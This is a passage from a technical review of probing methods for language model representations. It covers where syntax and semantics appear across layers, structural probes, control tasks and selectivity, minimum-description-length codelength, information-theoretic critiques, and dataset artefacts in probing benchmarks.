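Niu and colleagues raised a similar objection to a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which applied the ten sentence tasks from Conneau and colleagues to each layer of BERT-base. The study placed surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The surface tasks do peak lowest, but all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peak between layers 6 and 9. For the tense of the main verb, scores at layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.3 points. As Niu and colleagues acknowledge, tense and number, counted here as semantic, could just as well count as grammar, so the overlap is weaker evidence against a separation than it seems.

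Reporting a single best layer also leaves out a lot of variation. Niu and colleagues built a probe that learns which layers and tokens to weight in each sentence, and trained it on the ten tasks from 20 random starting points. The layer with the highest weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task, and also varied between training runs. The choice of token was much more consistent. For tense, the probe gave the most weight to the verb or its ending, and for swapped words it picked out the swapped pair. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) likewise found that part-of-speech information is more spread out than the peak at one layer suggests.

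### The same task under different linguistic theories

Linguists disagree about how to define semantic roles, and the choice of definition can change which layers probes find them in. PropBank uses a few numbered roles, such as ARG0 and ARG1, for all verbs. VerbNet assigns about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument, by verb class. FrameNet defines roles for each type of situation, such as Buyer and Seller for a purchase.

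Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet on the same sentences, so that only the labels differed. They probed a multilingual version of BERT-base with a linear classifier and learned separate layer-mixing weights for the verb and the participant. For the participant, the weights resembled those for syntactic dependencies under all three schemes. For the verb, the probe also relied on the dependency layers when trained on English PropBank labels, but with VerbNet and FrameNet labels it relied on lower layers, the same ones used by probes for the word itself. This makes sense, since a classifier has to identify a verb as being about buying before it can label someone a Buyer.

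The German data support this explanation. German PropBank behaved like the other two schemes, and its labels came from a corpus that linguists had first annotated with FrameNet roles. The broad order held in both languages, with basic word-level tasks lowest and natural language inference deepest. But Tenney and colleagues used PropBank roles, which are the closest to syntax of the three, so their result that semantic roles follow parsing doesn't apply to every definition of a semantic role. Under FrameNet, part of the information the probe needs sits below the layers it uses for syntax.

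### Finding whole trees

Edge probing supplies the linked words, so the probe doesn't have to recover the parse tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduces a probe for that task, which tests whether distances between word vectors match distances in the parse tree.

The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The concert caused a major stir", "a" and "major" both attach to "stir", so they are two links apart although they are neighbours in the text. "The" and "major" are four links apart, by way of "concert", "caused" and "stir". The structural probe learns a matrix B, a linear map that is the same for all sentences, and computes

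d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts B so that this squared distance matches the number of links as closely as possible for every pair of words in each training sentence. To recover a tree for a new sentence, an algorithm connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. The score is the share of these connections that are true links, ignoring labels and direction. A second probe of the same kind makes the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² approximate a word's depth, which is its number of links from the root of the tree.

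The distance has to be squared because ordinary distance can't reproduce most trees. If three words each attach to a fourth, they would have to be 1 away from the fourth and 2 away from each other. The fourth would then have to lie exactly halfway between every pair, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distance, every link can be a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them.

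Hewitt and Manning found suitable linear maps for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. Oliver's Notes, a personal website, gives their best scores as 79.8% of links recovered from layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% from layer 15 of BERT-large. Both layers are slightly above the middle of their networks. The scores are good evidence that a linear map can recover much of the syntax tree from these layers.

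### Generative models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed every layer of 25 models, from BERT to generative models such as Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes and small networks with one hidden layer to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense). In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form of 80% to 100% of words from the lowest layers. This accuracy fell with depth, most steeply in BERT and similar models and least in generative models with more than 5 billion parameters. Accuracy for inflection stayed near 90% or above in every layer.

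As in BERT, word identity is easiest to decode in the early layers, but inflection, which is part of grammar, is not concentrated in particular layers. The early-layer scores for word identity need caution because the probes may have done little more than memorise word forms. Li and Subramani measured selectivity, a probe's accuracy minus its accuracy when each word form has a random label, and found it close to zero for identity and between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best, as it does for ELMo.

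The pipeline order also implies that syntax builds up from single words to whole sentences. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tested this by combining the expected layer with a structural probe that used ordinary instead of squared distance. The probes were trained on 40,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences. In BERT-base and BERT-large, links inside phrases, such as "a major stir", had lower expected layers than links from the main verb to its subject and object. BERT therefore seems to build trees from the bottom up. In two sizes of GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, both kinds of link had similar expected layers. The bottom-up order may therefore be specific to encoders like BERT, but two small, old models are weak evidence about current ones.

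The same study compared sentences in which BERT preferred the correct verb form ("The senators behind the architect avoid") with those in which it did not. In the failures, the main verb's links formed earlier than usual in BERT-base and later than usual in BERT-large. The study infers that this step has a best depth. However, each model failed on fewer than 20 of 1,000 sentences, and the shift went in opposite directions in the two models.

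For more recent models, the best evidence on syntax comes from a probe of whole sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1 to 9 billion weights from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. It paired each of 50,000 ordinary sentences with a copy damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained a linear probe to tell the two apart from the last token's vector. The probe used the last token because, in a left-to-right model, only that token's vector can draw on the whole sentence.

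Although the probe was trained on crude errors, it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on three English benchmarks better than the models' own probabilities did. It was worse than those probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it was not simply detecting unlikely text. Middle layers generally gave the best results, as they did for syntax trees in BERT. But probes also worked on small random samples of vector components from all layers, which suggests that the information is spread over most of the network. This fits Niu and colleagues' account better than a strict pipeline does.

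In the most extensive comparison of layers, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (November 2026) trained linear probes on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The probes classified texts in 31 languages on 24 tasks, none with grammatical labels, using the average of each text's token vectors. They performed best about 70% of the way up the layers in Qwen3 and about 50% in the other two families, for an average of 60%.

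Odonnat and colleagues also compared vectors from different points inside each layer. Most studies use a layer's final output. Using that output, probes at 60% depth were about half a point more accurate on average than probes at the last layer, though in one model they were less accurate. Probes at 60% depth that used the vector just after the layer's second normalisation step were 2.4 points more accurate than the same last-layer baseline. Normalisation only rescales a vector, so most of the extra gain probably comes from making the information easier for a linear probe to use, not from adding information. Where in a layer a researcher takes the vector can therefore affect accuracy more than which layer they choose.

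The 60% figure is close to the depth at which Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered syntax trees best, although the two tasks have little in common. If meaning were concentrated above syntax, classification by content would probably work best nearer the top. This is a loose comparison because it compares averaged vectors from new generative models with word vectors from BERT, but it does not support the idea that semantics belongs to the highest layers.

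## Separating what the probe learns from what the representation holds

A probe is a trained classifier, and the labels it trains on contain information about grammar. With enough labelled words and enough weights, it could learn much of part-of-speech tagging from those labels and use the vectors for little more than telling words apart. An accuracy of 97% might then reflect the probe's training data more than the encoder. From 2018 on, researchers proposed several ways to separate the two contributions, and some of them argued that the distinction makes no sense.

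### Untrained encoders that score well

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, came across the problem while comparing encoders trained on different tasks, such as language modelling and translation. As a baseline, they included a recurrent network with entirely random weights, including the starting vectors. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted parts of speech (45 tags) and supertags (1,327 tags that specify how a word combines with its neighbours). They also scored a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

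| Task | Probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Random encoder | Best trained encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Supertags | all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the random encoder scored only about 3 points below the best trained encoder on parts of speech and 8 below on supertags. The random starting vectors alone gave 90.2% on parts of speech, almost exactly the score of the most-frequent-tag rule. A random vector contains nothing about grammar, but it is the same every time the word occurs, so the probe can use it to identify the word and learn from the labels which part of speech goes with it. The layers above add traces of the neighbouring words, so the probe can also memorise combinations of words. With 1%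 of the data, roughly 400 sentences, there are too few combinations for this to work.

Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training a classifier to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector. The random encoder did better than every trained one. Because the trained encoders still do better on grammar, this is good evidence that their vectors hold something more useful than a list of nearby words. The result also means that a good score alone does not show that an encoder has learned grammar, though Ray Choudhury and Kalra later attributed much of the random encoders' success to biases in the test datasets.

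*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. It compares a pretrained Transformer with 100 copies that keep its starting vectors but have random weights in the layers above, and counts only what the pretrained model adds. In one task, a linear probe reads spatial position from the vectors. The probe still explained about 38% of the variance when applied to the last layer of the random copies. A comparison with guessing would have credited all of that to the model. The pretrained model did far better than the copies in its final layers, so in this case the conclusion held under the stricter test.

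### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by training it on ELMo's vectors with random labels. This differs from using a random encoder, which changes the vectors and keeps the original labels.

For part of speech, they drew one tag at random for each word type, with common tags drawn more often. "Run" might become a determiner and "the" a plural noun, and each keeps its tag in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. It can only guess for words that do not occur in its training data. Hewitt and Liang define

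selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

Their second task was to identify the word that each word in a sentence depends on. Random tags don't suit this task, so they randomly assigned each word type to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The counterpart of the linear probe here is a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words as hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a matrix of weights.

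| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that is its figure with dropout.)

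On part of speech, the linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer differ by 0.1 points. The probe with the hidden layer can also memorise random tags for most of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. On dependency edges, the hidden layer adds 3.3 points, but the probe does even better on the random behaviours. The extra points could come from ELMo, from memorisation or from both.

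Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the larger probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% but lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised selectivity on dependency edges from −0.7 to 6.2, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Training on fewer sentences helped on part of speech but hurt a lot on dependency edges. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most common safeguard in earlier probing work, but it did not reliably help the probes with hidden layers. On part of speech, the selectivity of the larger one fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Stopping the training early made little difference on part of speech, though it helped these probes on dependency edges.

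Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

### What a low selectivity means

Selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. A linear probe for part of speech scores 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity is higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, so the probe can rely on it more there. On an untrained network on top of ELMo's starting vectors, the probe scores 96.3%, almost the same as on the second layer, with a selectivity of only 20.6. The second layer seems to have gained almost nothing from training if judged by accuracy alone, but its higher selectivity suggests that the probe predicts part of speech from it in a different way than from the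 untrained network.

Negative selectivity does not prove that a representation lacks a property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout the training of two language models for the length of a word's dependency link and for the word's depth in the tree. The control task is easier because its labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify, while length and depth depend on the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so changes in it can be informative even when it is negative.

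In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can solve a control task. If that were true, changing the encoder should not affect control accuracy. They tested this by replacing all of GPT-2's weights with random ones. The control accuracy of a linear probe fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and that of a probe with hidden layers fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. Their own method, which has no separate classifier, trains a sequence of vectors that is placed before the text and leads the language model to output the label. With random weights, its control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, about what it would get by always choosing the most common tag.

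The pretrained model therefore helped with the random task, probably because its vectors make words easy to tell apart. As a result, the two kinds of control lead to different conclusions about the prompting method. It had the lowest selectivity of the three (19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe), but it also learned the least from a random encoder, scoring 13.1% on real parts of speech where the linear probe scored 38.8%. Li and colleagues trained each method for a single pass through the data, so slow learning may explain part of the drop on the random encoder. Even so, the result shows that control accuracy depends on the model being probed as well as on the probe.

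Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation at all, because learning words is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at remembering words. Pimentel and colleagues also reinterpret a mistake that Hewitt and Liang had noticed. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, though the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe had combined two cues, "name" and "ends in -s", that the encoder had not combined. Pimentel and colleagues see the mistake as a reason to use a better probe. Both sides agree that the probe can combine cues by itself, but they disagree about whether a measure of the encoder should count the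 result.

Control tasks also have practical limits. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy between two trained classifiers, and *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the bound on its error is twice that for a single accuracy, so detecting small differences in selectivity takes more data. When no test word occurs in the training data, control labels are unpredictable by design. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, gives this as a reason not to use control tasks. Splitting the data this way prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising each word's label, but the probe could still learn a general rule from its training labels.

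The idea also applies beyond words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from a model's internal states at different positions in its step-by-step reasoning. A probe could do well just by recognising the position and learning how often that position leads to success. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

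### Codelength

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts labels, but not how much data or how many weights it needed to do so. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines the probe's performance and the effort needed to achieve it into a single measure, in bits.

Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a classifier that gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for that label: 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, one bit if it is 0.5, and 3.3 bits if it is 0.1. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it. Otherwise, Alice could send the labels in zero bits by using a probe that had memorised them all.

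The *online code* includes this cost without ever sending the probe. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its initial weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far, and continue until Bob has everything. The total is

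L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors),

where tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, θᵢ are the probe's weights after training on them, and the sum runs over every block but the last.

For example, 100 labels in four classes might be sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Using the probe might reduce this to 1.0 bits per label in the second block and 0.4 in the third for a real linguistic property, but only to 1.9 and 1.6 for random labels.

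| Block | Real property | Random labels | No probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 10 labels | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 20 |
| Next 30 labels | 30 × 1.0 = 30 | 30 × 1.9 = 57 | 60 |
| Last 60 labels | 60 × 0.4 = 24 | 60 × 1.6 = 96 | 120 |
| Total | 74 bits | 173 bits | 200 bits |

A probe that learns quickly needs fewer bits for all the later blocks, so the codelength summarises the whole learning curve. The codelength also splits into the bits for encoding the labels and the bits for learning the probe. If a probe trained on all 100 real labels needed 0.3 bits per label, encoding the labels would take 30 of the 74 bits, and learning the probe would take the other 44.

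Voita and Titov applied minimum description length probing to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, using the probe with two hidden layers that had shown low selectivity.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
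| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

In layer 1, the accuracies for the real tags and the random control labels are less than six points apart, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to send. The training data has about 950,000 words, so the real tags take roughly 0.1 bits per word and the control labels a little over half a bit. Sending the tags without a probe would take 5.5 bits per word.

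For the starting vectors, accuracy is higher on the control task than on the real one. A word's random tag is the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn it perfectly from the word alone, whereas a word's real tag can vary with context. The code for the real tags is still much shorter, presumably because similar words tend to share a part of speech and the probe can generalise from a few of them. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. In eight of them, accuracy on the starting vectors was higher for the control task, but the code was always shorter for the real tags.

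They also tried a *variational code*, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where α is a distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training had to move the weights, and the second is the cost of the labels. Weights that need little precision are cheap to send, and training removes units that do not earn their cost. A probe on layer 1 that started with two hidden layers' worth of 1,000-unit inputs kept only 55 and 35 of those units for real tags, but 272 and 260 for random ones. The resulting codelengths, 85 and 470 kilobits, are close to those of the online code.

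Codelength also distinguishes trained encoders from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov made this comparison using the edge probing tasks and the random version of ELMo from Tenney and colleagues.

| Task | Accuracy, trained (layer 1) | Accuracy, random | Codelength, starting vectors | Codelength, random | Codelength, trained (layer 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
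| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 365 | 212 |

On constituents and semantic roles, the random encoder saves hardly anything over the starting vectors. On dependencies, it achieves about two thirds of the trained encoder's saving, so random mixing of context remains a serious alternative explanation there. Ray Choudhury and Kalra objected that plain accuracy also separates the two encoders once the biases in the test data are removed.

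Codelengths are comparable only on the same dataset because, as Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, the total grows without limit as labels are added. They propose measuring how many bits of uncertainty about a label the vector removes after the probe has seen N examples, and plotting this against N. The value is negative when the probe does worse than a simple estimate of how common each label is. This happened with BERT on dependency labels when there was very little data, because its large vectors led the probe to overfit. On English parts of speech, random word vectors started far behind trained fixed ones but slowly approached them as the data grew, much as Zhang and Bowman's random encoder had.

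### The argument from mutual information

These methods all assume that some representations hold more about grammar than others. Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in the standard sense of information, this is false. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a linguistic property T:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), apart from chance variation in the test data. H(T) minus that loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information between the property and the vector, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view there is no reason to prefer a simple probe, and no difference between a probe that learns the task and one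 that finds the information in the vectors.

The data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had already applied to layers, implies that the vectors R can't contain more information about the syntactic property T than the sentence S does, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). If different sentences never produce the same vectors, you can in principle work out the sentence from the vectors, and the same inequality applies in reverse, giving I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R). The two quantities must then be equal, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about the syntactic property as the sentence does, whatever the encoder has learned.

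Pimentel and colleagues call the assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are very unlikely to have exactly the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for Transformer language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They found no identical vectors in billions of tests on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from a model's internal vectors. According to the proof, the property holds before training, when the weights are random, and training preserves it. A random Transformer therefore contains as much information about grammar as a trained one, so mutual information can't tell them apart.

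In practice, no probe reaches the theoretical limit. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each combination of language, task and type of vector, and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits and fixed word vectors reduced it to 0.39, a difference of 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages, and in the others it often did slightly worse. That is impossible in theory and happens only because the probes learn from limited data. On dependency labels BERT was always ahead, by 12% in English and less elsewhere. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define and measure how easily a probe can extract a property rather than how much information is present.

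Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between probe and representation. They write the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p ‖ q),

where the last term is the gap between the true probabilities p and the probe's estimates q. A lower loss can come from a more informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task better. This works for comparing two losses, but it does not make the two explanations alternatives for a loss near zero. The last term is never negative, so such a loss requires both an informative representation and a good probe.

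Zhu and Rudzicz also show that control tasks have almost the same error as the baselines that Pimentel and colleagues used, which strip context from the vectors. They conclude that the two criteria for choosing probes agree closely. But in their experiments with over 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. The correlation between accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion was about as low, so the experiments do little to support close agreement.

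### Information that a limited reader can extract

An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate V-information, where V is the set of classifiers available to the reader. They replace each uncertainty in the definition of mutual information with the lowest average loss that a classifier in V can achieve:

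H_V(T | R) = the minimum over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](T)],

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If four labels are equally common, H_V(T) is 2 bits. If the best linear probe needs 0.3 bits per label given the vectors, they have 1.7 bits of V-information for linear probes, even if a larger probe could extract more. When V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as mutual information. For smaller sets, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. Decryption does this, and an encoder's layers can too.

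Under this definition, a researcher who chooses a linear probe is asking whether the property is available in linear form, not guarding against memorisation. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) adopted this view and used it to correct a flaw in the usual comparison with a lexical baseline. If a vector encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words like "Met", where the word alone does not settle it, a probe would score worse on this vector than on the starting vector, because most words are not ambiguous. Subtracting the baseline would then suggest that context had contributed nothing.

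Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline vector B in both cases:

score from [B; R] − score from [B; 0].

The first probe receives the baseline vector concatenated with the representation, and the second receives the baseline vector concatenated with zeros. The representation only has to supply information that the baseline lacks. If loss is the score, the difference between the two probes' losses estimates conditional V-information.

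Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to RoBERTa with linear probes. By the usual comparison, part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information not available in the starting vectors persists into much deeper layers, and that only the information supplied by the word itself is lost. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same pattern across layers. Some of the evidence that encoders represent part of speech mainly in their lower layers may therefore come from the gradual loss of word identity.

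### One pair of layers under different measures

The table compares ELMo's two layers on part of speech and shows how much the choice of measure matters. The V-information figures come from a different corpus and a coarser tag set, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Measure | Question it answers | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How often does a linear probe predict the right tag? | 97.2% | 96.6% |
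| Gain over a random encoder | How much does pretraining add to that accuracy? | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Selectivity | How much better does the probe do on real tags than on tags it must memorise? | 26.0 points | 31.4 points |
| Codelength | How many bits do the tags take, including the cost of learning them? | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits |
| Mutual information | What could a reader with unlimited data and computing power infer? | equal | equal |
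| V-information, minus the baseline's | How much more can a linear probe get from this layer than from the starting vectors? | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Conditional V-information | What does the layer add for a linear probe that already has the starting vectors? | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits |

Layer 2 ranks above layer 1 only on selectivity. Conditional probing partly supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation that layer 1 leads on the other measures because its vectors give easier access to word identity. Giving the probe the starting vectors along with either layer halves the difference between the layers, but layer 1 stays ahead, so this easier access does not account for all of its lead. Layer 2's selectivity is higher largely because the control task's random tags are harder to learn from its vectors. Selectivity is therefore better for choosing between probes on the same vectors than for ranking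 layers or encoders by what they hold.

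## Artefacts in the datasets used for probing

The researchers who proposed control tasks and codelength blamed misleading scores mainly on the probe, which can learn a task with little help from the encoder. Ray Choudhury and Kalra instead blame the test data, arguing that random encoders often score nearly as well as trained ones because the standard datasets contain annotation artefacts. These are regularities, introduced when a dataset is made, that make the label predictable without the ability the dataset is meant to test.

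The study examined 17 datasets for ten tasks, all from the suites of Tenney and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. It used the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa as encoders, along with a copy of each with random weights. It trained a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on each encoder's top layer.

### Three ways to score without context

The main artefact is that many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can get them right by remembering them. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define three rules that don't use the rest of the sentence. Their example is "Google", which is an organisation when it refers to the company but not an entity when it refers to the search engine.

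- The exact rule applies when "Google" has only one label in the training data, and repeats that label.
- The frequency rule also covers words with several labels. If "Google" is an organisation in 8 of 10 training examples, the rule predicts "organisation" 80% of the time.
- The uniform rule ignores these frequencies and picks labels with equal chances. It serves as a baseline.

By one count, 98.06% of the test items for part of speech in OntoNotes occur in the training data with a single label. The share is 70.53% for named entities in the same corpus, 32.07% for semantic roles, and 3.35% for relation classification in the SemEval dataset. Much of this variation is probably due to the size of the items, since a pair of phrases recurs less often than a single word.

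The 98.06% figure can't quite match the definition. Over 40% of the running words in English prose are words that can take more than one part of speech, and many of these would appear with at least two in a training set of two million words. The frequency rule should also solve everything that the exact rule solves, yet its figure for the same dataset is only 65.40%. The 98.06% looks more like the share of test words that occur at all in the training data.

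### Filtering the test data

A repeated item is only an opportunity to memorise. To find out whether probes take it, Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed every test item that a rule can solve and scored the same trained probes on the rest. They measured the loss relative to the original score:

drop = 100 × (original accuracy − filtered accuracy) / original accuracy

After the exact rule is used to filter the OntoNotes part-of-speech items, a linear probe scores 81.62% on the remaining items with BERT and 17.43% with BERT's random copy. Filtering lowers the random encoders' scores by a larger percentage than the pretrained encoders' scores on 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that random encoders score well largely because of memorised items, and that a plain probe can distinguish them from pretrained encoders once those items are removed.

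The table gives the linear probe's accuracy on BERT and its random copy before and after filtering. The unfiltered scores follow from the filtered scores and the percentage drops. EWT is the English Web Treebank, a corpus of web text.

| Dataset | Items the exact rule covers | BERT | Random copy | BERT's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, OntoNotes | 98% | 96.5 → 81.6 | 62.1 → 17.4 | 34 → 64 |
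| Part of speech, EWT | 90% | 94.4 → 79.7 | 63.5 → 25.9 | 31 → 54 |
| Named entities, OntoNotes | 71% | 92.9 → 88.0 | 50.7 → 35.8 | 42 → 52 |
| Constituents, OntoNotes | 45% | 71.7 → 62.2 | 46.2 → 38.2 | 26 → 24 |
| Dependency arcs, EWT | 42% | 69.7 → 66.5 | 66.4 → 62.7 | 3 → 4 |
| Dependency labels, EWT | 38% | 76.0 → 69.4 | 46.1 → 32.6 | 30 → 37 |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 32% | 73.3 → 67.8 | 51.0 → 44.5 | 22 → 23 |
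| Winograd-style pronouns | 29% | 50.6 → 48.4 | 50.2 → 49.7 | 0 → −1 |
| Relation classification, SemEval | 3% | 56.2 → 55.1 | 22.6 → 22.4 | 34 → 33 |

Repetition clearly matters for parts of speech and named entities. For constituents, semantic roles and relations, BERT was already far ahead of the random copy, and filtering barely changes its lead. On constituents, BERT loses more points than the random copy (9.6 against 8.0). The random copy's drop is larger only as a percentage, because it starts from a lower score.

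The near-ties that started the debate also came from other encoders, the random recurrent networks of Zhang and Bowman and of Voita and Titov, which scored above 93% on parts of speech. The random BERT reaches about 62% with a linear probe and 80% with a probe that has a hidden layer, so there was no near-tie for the filter to explain. Finding out whether repetition accounts for the recurrent networks' scores would require running the same experiment on them.

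On two tasks the encoders are hard to separate even after filtering. In dependency-arc prediction, the probe must decide whether two words are linked. BERT scores 66.54% on the filtered EWT data and its random copy 62.66%. The design of the probe explains much of this. Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the vectors of the two words, so a linear probe computes

W(h₁ + h₂)/2 + b = Wh₁/2 + Wh₂/2 + b.

The probe can only add up separate scores for the two words. Liu and colleagues had avoided this problem by including the product of the vectors. Adding a hidden layer also helps, raising performance to 79.26% and 72.65%. The linear probe's low results are therefore weak evidence about whether BERT encodes the links.

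On the Winograd-style pronoun task, where the probe decides whether a pronoun refers to a given phrase, BERT scores 48.37% and its random copy 49.70%, both at the level of guessing. Only about 670 test items remain after filtering, so chance can move either score by almost four points. A probe with a hidden layer reaches 59.94% on BERT but only 51.63% on RoBERTa. The probes also had fewer than 1,800 training examples. These results are too weak to show that the encoders lack the information.

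### Unequal labels in coreference

The OntoNotes coreference data have a different flaw, class imbalance. In 78.33% of the test pairs, the two phrases do not refer to the same thing, so a probe that always predicts "no" achieves that accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra nevertheless report accuracy, not F1, on this task. When they removed the memorisable items, the linear probes' accuracy rose instead of falling, and it rose more for the random encoders than for the trained ones.

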